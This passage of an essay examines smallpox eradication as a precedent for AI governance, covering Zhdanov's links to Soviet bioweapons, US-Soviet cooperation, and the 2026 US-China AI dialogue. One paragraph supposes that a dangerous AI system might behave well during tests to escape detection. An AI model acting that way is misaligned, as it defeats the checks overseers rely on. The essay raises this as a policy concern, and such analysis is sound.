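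Zhdanov's importance to the Soviet bioweapons programme is less certain. In an article for The American Prospect in 2000, Orent called him "perhaps the principal initiator" of Soviet bioweapons research. This overstates his role, because the research began in 1928, when he was fourteen. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that nearly all former weapons scientists gave the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov the main credit for the programme's expansion around 1971.

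*Deception & Misdirection*, a polemic from the Capital Research Center, a conservative American think tank, claims that Zhdanov proposed eradication to make smallpox a better weapon, since vaccination would stop once the disease was gone. It offers no direct evidence of this motive, and it quotes Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected from the weapons programme, as doubting that weapons were Zhdanov's main reason. Zhdanov also made his proposal fourteen years before the council existed, and the Soviet Union had ordinary reasons to want smallpox gone.

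In Bukrinskaya's memoir, a Dutch colleague remembers Zhdanov warning a scientific congress in Mexico about genetically engineered weapons and calling for strict controls. The memoir gives no date for the speech, so Zhdanov may have changed his mind later, or he may have been warning in public against work he was directing in secret.

None of this changes how many people smallpox would have killed, and someone can do enormous good in one job and dangerous work in another. But "the best person who ever lived" is a judgement on a whole life, and MacAskill's article does not mention the weapons, although Irlam's essay does in its first paragraph. The Future of Life Institute's position was even more awkward, because in 2019 it had given its award to the biologist Matthew Meselson for his work towards the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program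 of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet programme violated that treaty from 1975 on.

A full account of Zhdanov's impact should subtract the danger he added. Suppose the bioweapons programme raised the chance of a disaster killing 100 million people by one percentage point. The expected loss would be 1 million lives, half the number he saved if he ended smallpox one year sooner. The programme would probably have gone ahead without him, but by the same reasoning he deserves less credit for eradicating smallpox if another Soviet official would have proposed it.

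### A lesson for people working on AI safety

The writer who raised the HIV argument in 2026 also drew a lesson for people concerned about AI safety and biosecurity, who may assume that better qualified or better connected people are making the important decisions. In 1966 many leaders in global health thought smallpox eradication was unrealistic. It succeeded because enough people kept pushing for it, often with little authority and incomplete information.

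Zhdanov is a poor example of this, because he was a deputy minister who led a superpower's delegation and could offer 25 million doses of vaccine. Foege fits better, because he was a young doctor with too little vaccine who tried a method that went against the usual advice. If the method had failed, his teams would have seen within weeks that the outbreaks weren't stopping, and they could have gone back to mass vaccination when more vaccine arrived. People who act against expert advice on AI may not find out so quickly that they are wrong, or be able to undo a mistake.

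The doubters of 1966 also had good reasons. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and the malaria campaign was failing. The supporters of those campaigns had also persisted. Foege told the Future of Life Institute that yellow fever survived in forest primates that nobody could vaccinate, and that the malaria campaign came before the necessary technology existed. Persistence mattered in the smallpox campaign, but it worked because smallpox had neither problem and could be eradicated with the tools available.

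One success still shows that individuals can sometimes make a vast difference, and a small chance of doing so may be worth taking. Someone with a one in a thousand chance of ending smallpox a year sooner would have saved 2,000 lives on average. The same calculation for AI safety requires estimates of the chance of success and the harm prevented, and the history of smallpox provides neither.

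## The argument that rivals can cooperate, and whether it applies to AI

Writers also use smallpox to argue that hostile governments can work together against a common threat. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supported the same successful campaign through the WHO, which could not compel either of them to take part. If two countries with nuclear missiles aimed at each other could do that, perhaps the United States and China can manage the dangers of AI.

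### Why the superpowers cooperated

Each superpower supplied something the other could not easily have replaced. According to Manela, the Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion doses of vaccine, and no other country had the factories to make so many. The United States gave $25 million directly to the programme and was the largest contributor to the WHO's general budget. Manela considers the campaign arguably the most successful superpower collaboration of the Cold War.

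Both governments had selfish reasons to take part. The Soviet Union wanted to stop travellers from bringing in smallpox, and it also wanted influence. Its leaders saw the malaria campaign, in which they had no role, as an American bid for power in poor countries, and a smallpox campaign would let them take the initiative. The American delegates said nothing in support of the proposal in 1958 or 1959. Officials in Washington thought that if the Soviets wanted to cooperate on health, they could help with malaria.

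By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. The United Nations had declared that year International Cooperation Year, so President Johnson's staff were looking for something to announce. Smallpox eradication was cheap and uncontroversial. Johnson presented it to the world as a way to rise above the Cold War. At home, one of his officials defended American health aid as a weapon in that war, arguing that disease and poverty were the best breeding place for communism.

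*Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS, looks for lessons that the United States and China could use today. It gives three reasons for the campaign's success: eradication served each superpower's own interests, the WHO brought them together, and health experts could work without much political interference. The United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year to keep smallpox out and spent $32 million in total on eradicating it abroad, so it would have recovered the money in about two years even if nobody else had benefited.

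The experts' freedom mattered in practice. The Soviets at first objected to Henderson because they thought a Russian should lead a programme that their country had proposed. In 1967 Dmitry Venediktov, the head of their delegation, told Henderson that they had checked him out and would support him. Henderson made sure that the Soviet Union got credit for the idea, and when some of its vaccine was poor, he raised the problem privately. He also asked American and Soviet diplomats to press uncooperative health ministries. Henderson remembered only one political failure in the collaboration, when the Soviet co-author of the final report refused to include a quotation from the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela thinks Henderson made the relationship sound smoother than it was, but agrees that the programme could hardly have started without both countries.

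Manela and CSIS both call the WHO indispensable, partly because the superpowers could let it take credit they would not have given each other. But most of the vaccine did not pass through the WHO. The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses directly to the countries that needed them, and the United States gave 190 million that way. Much of the cooperation was therefore two governments working separately towards the same goal. If one had stopped, the campaign would have suffered, but the other could have continued without putting itself in danger. An agreement to limit AI would be harder to keep, because a country that kept to it could fall behind one that didn't.

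### How Ord and other effective altruists use the story

In an essay from December 2014 that is well known among effective altruists, the history of smallpox is humanity's war against a mad god. Near the end, sworn enemies join forces, and Zhdanov and Henderson are among the heroes. The essay is also an appeal to remember what people can do when they unite against what is broken in the world. Others later made it into an animated film. The Future of Life Institute connected smallpox eradication with existential risk more directly by giving Zhdanov and Foege an award that had previously gone to people who helped prevent nuclear war.

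The essay is moving, but smallpox was an enemy that people did not create and could fight without giving up anything they valued. People are building AI as a product because they want what it can do.

Ord is more cautious about cooperation. In the introduction to *The Precipice* (2020), he writes that human action causes the greatest risks and can also address them. But he adds that existential risks require countries and generations to coordinate "in ways that go beyond what we have achieved so far". Smallpox had been gone for forty years by then, so even that success falls short of what Ord thinks is needed.

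Later in *The Precipice*, in the pandemics section of the "Future risks" chapter (available in Japanese translation), Ord counts smallpox eradication among humanity's greatest achievements. He uses it to show how far medicine and public health have come, and suggests that the same health systems would give some protection against an engineered pandemic. He doesn't present it there as an example of rivals cooperating. Most of the section's other references to smallpox are warnings about laboratory accidents and weapons.

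*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an interview published when the book came out. In it, Arden Koehler asked Ord why he expected humanity to bring existential risk under control. He pointed to environmentalism and animal welfare, which had become part of ordinary morality within a generation. Koehler replied that climate change and factory farming were still getting worse. Ord accepted that moral arguments do not always win, and was doubtful about AI in particular. He said governments had argued for decades over who should cut carbon emissions first, although the science was fairly clear. The case that AI is dangerous is more abstract, and he was "just not sure" that the world's political processes would handle it well. The use of smallpox as a model for dealing with existential risk therefore comes mainly from other writers.

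### Governments gain from AI

No government wanted smallpox among its own people, and no company made money by spreading it. By contrast, governments and companies expect wealth, scientific discoveries and military power from AI, and the most capable systems may bring the largest gains and the largest risks.

Nobody would gain from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, so rivals have a strong common interest in preventing one, as a defender of the comparison can point out. But they may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and each may hope that the other will bear the burden of preventing it. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord gave the example of Britain, which has about 1 percent of the world's people. A British government that counts only benefits to its own citizens will undervalue protection against extinction by a factor of about 100, even before considering future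 generations. Ord did not conclude that governments would do nothing, since a hundredth of an enormous benefit can still be worth paying for. With smallpox, though, the United States could justify its whole contribution by what it would save at home.

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report on which Ord gave comments, uses a different precedent, the Montreal Protocol. This treaty came into force in 1989 and limits the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every country has ratified it, although no central body enforces it and many of the benefits will go to people not yet born. The protocol is a closer parallel to AI than smallpox eradication is, because companies were profiting from the chemicals. But they could switch to others that did the same jobs. Governments have no such substitute for the most capable AI systems, unless researchers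 find out how to make those systems safe. The report warns that many existential risks may be much harder to deal with than the ozone layer, and may require "unprecedented global cooperation".

### The Soviet smallpox weapons

The Soviet Union also developed smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate it. According to the "Future risks" chapter, a 1971 weapons test accidentally infected people on a nearby ship, causing an outbreak that reached ten people and killed three. The weapons programme employed more than 9,000 scientists at its height and continued for almost twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Tucker, reviewing Henderson's memoir in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the production of smallpox weapons "a shocking betrayal" of the eradication campaign.

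The Soviet Union sent the smallpox vaccine it had offered but broke its promise to give up biological weapons. It had reason to send the vaccine, because doing so made the country safer and more popular, and other countries could count the vaccine when it arrived. But the Soviet military thought it would gain by cheating on the weapons promise, and nobody could inspect the secret laboratories. Eradication even made smallpox more dangerous as a weapon, because countries stopped routine vaccination in the early 1980s and their people gradually became vulnerable.

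The most serious problem with using smallpox as a precedent for AI is that its history is encouraging about promises to contribute something but discouraging about promises to give something up. Governments that agreed to share safety research would be promising to contribute, as they did with vaccine. If they agreed not to build certain systems, they would be promising to give something up, and each would worry that the others were building them in secret.

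The weapons programme did not prevent eradication, so the smallpox case can still support a modest version of the hopeful argument, that rivals can finish a shared project even when one of them is behaving very badly elsewhere. Whether this is enough for AI depends on how much damage secret cheating can do. The Soviet programme left a danger that the United States was still spending money to guard against in 2003, when Henderson was helping it to buy 200 million doses of vaccine. But the programme did not bring smallpox back, so the world kept nearly all the benefit of eradication. With AI, a single secret project could undo the whole benefit of an agreement if the system it produced caused a catastrophe.

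Better inspection could make such promises easier to trust. Ord points out that the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have ways of checking whether countries comply, while the Biological Weapons Convention has only four staff and no effective way to check. Negotiators working on AI would learn more from those treaties than from the smallpox campaign, which never had to stop a government from building something it wanted.

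### The remedy and the rash

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate because it had recognisable symptoms, no animal host and a good vaccine. According to CSIS, experts have assessed more than 90 other infectious diseases and think only seven might be eradicable. Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire fighting* adds that the smallpox virus mutated slowly, and that most natural diseases that could cause a pandemic lack at least one of these advantages.

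CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. Four of the others failed, including the malaria campaign, and two are unfinished. The polio campaign began in 1988 and was meant to finish by 2000. It has cut cases by 99.9 percent and cost more than $18 billion, but people without symptoms can spread polio, and the virus survives. Eradicating Guinea worm requires no vaccine, only clean water and changes in behaviour. A campaign that began in 1986 had reduced it to ten reported human cases in 2025, but animals can also carry the worm, which makes the last cases very hard to prevent.

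These campaigns show that political agreement can achieve little when the problem is difficult. The malaria campaign failed despite having far more support than the early smallpox programme. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whom Manela quotes, joked that "Having vaccine, we identified smallpox." Health officials could choose the disease they were most likely to defeat, but governments worried about AI cannot switch to an easier problem.

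Rivals in AI also lack an equivalent of the smallpox vaccine. Researchers have not agreed on a reliable way to ensure that an AI system much more capable than people will do what people want. Manela partly answers this objection by noting that a smallpox vaccine had existed since 1796 and was not enough. Governments first had to see the disease as a problem for the whole world. They could see AI that way now and look for a remedy together. In a small example of such cooperation during the smallpox campaign, the United States, the Soviet Union and three other countries wrote a common manual for making and testing vaccine. Rivals could agree on safety tests for AI in much the same way. But the manual helped factories copy a product that everyone knew could work, while common AI tests would be useful only to the extent that researchers understood what to test for.

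Searchers could also recognise smallpox by its rash. A dangerous AI system might behave well during tests, and its developers might keep it inside the company. Inspectors could look for the large data centres where developers train the most capable systems, but they could find one without learning whether the system inside was safe. Monitoring AI closely enough might be impossible, or might require surveillance that free countries would not accept.

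In one way the comparison makes AI look easier. Most of the benefit of eradication comes when cases reach zero, but halving the chance of an AI catastrophe would be an enormous achievement. Even for diseases, Henderson came to prefer permanent control programmes. According to Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote in his memoir that he doubted the world had the technology or the commitment for another eradication campaign. Controlling AI would probably be permanent too, because people would have to keep it safe for as long as they used it, whereas vaccinators could stop work once smallpox was gone.

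### A catastrophe allows no second attempt

The malaria campaign failed, but health officials could apply its lessons to smallpox. Ord writes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error", because nobody gets another chance after an existential catastrophe.

A programme that worked nine times out of ten would be a triumph in global health, but that success rate might not be good enough for AI. Suppose governments cooperated so well that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI fell to 1 percent per decade. The chance of getting through a century would be 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, so humanity would still have roughly a one in ten chance of losing its future.

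But not every AI failure would be an existential catastrophe, and governments can learn from smaller ones. They have done this with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders found exchanging messages dangerously slow, so they afterwards set up a direct line between their governments. This is a better model for AI than a failed eradication campaign, because the two sides learned from a disaster they had narrowly avoided. Learning from near misses works only if the warning comes before the catastrophe and both sides take it seriously.

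### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

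These statements partly meet the condition that cooperation should serve each side's interests. Neither government wants to lose control of its AI systems, and each would benefit from hearing quickly about an accident in the other country. The incident channel resembles the direct line of the 1960s. It could also serve some of the purpose that case reports served for smallpox, if both sides report honestly.

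The other conditions are mostly missing. The dialogue is between two governments, with no equivalent of the WHO to organise the work or take the credit. Regular meetings might let experts build the kind of trust Henderson and Venediktov had. But Manela thinks the smallpox officials got on partly because their leaders paid so little attention to them, and presidents are unlikely to ignore AI. The two countries also haven't agreed on a remedy or announced a way to check whether either is keeping its word.

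The smallpox campaign also began weakly and went seven years without a serious budget, which is a reason not to dismiss the 2026 statements for being vague. But smallpox did not change between 1959 and 1966, and the same vaccine still worked. AI systems are improving so quickly that an agreement that took seven years to become serious might come too late.
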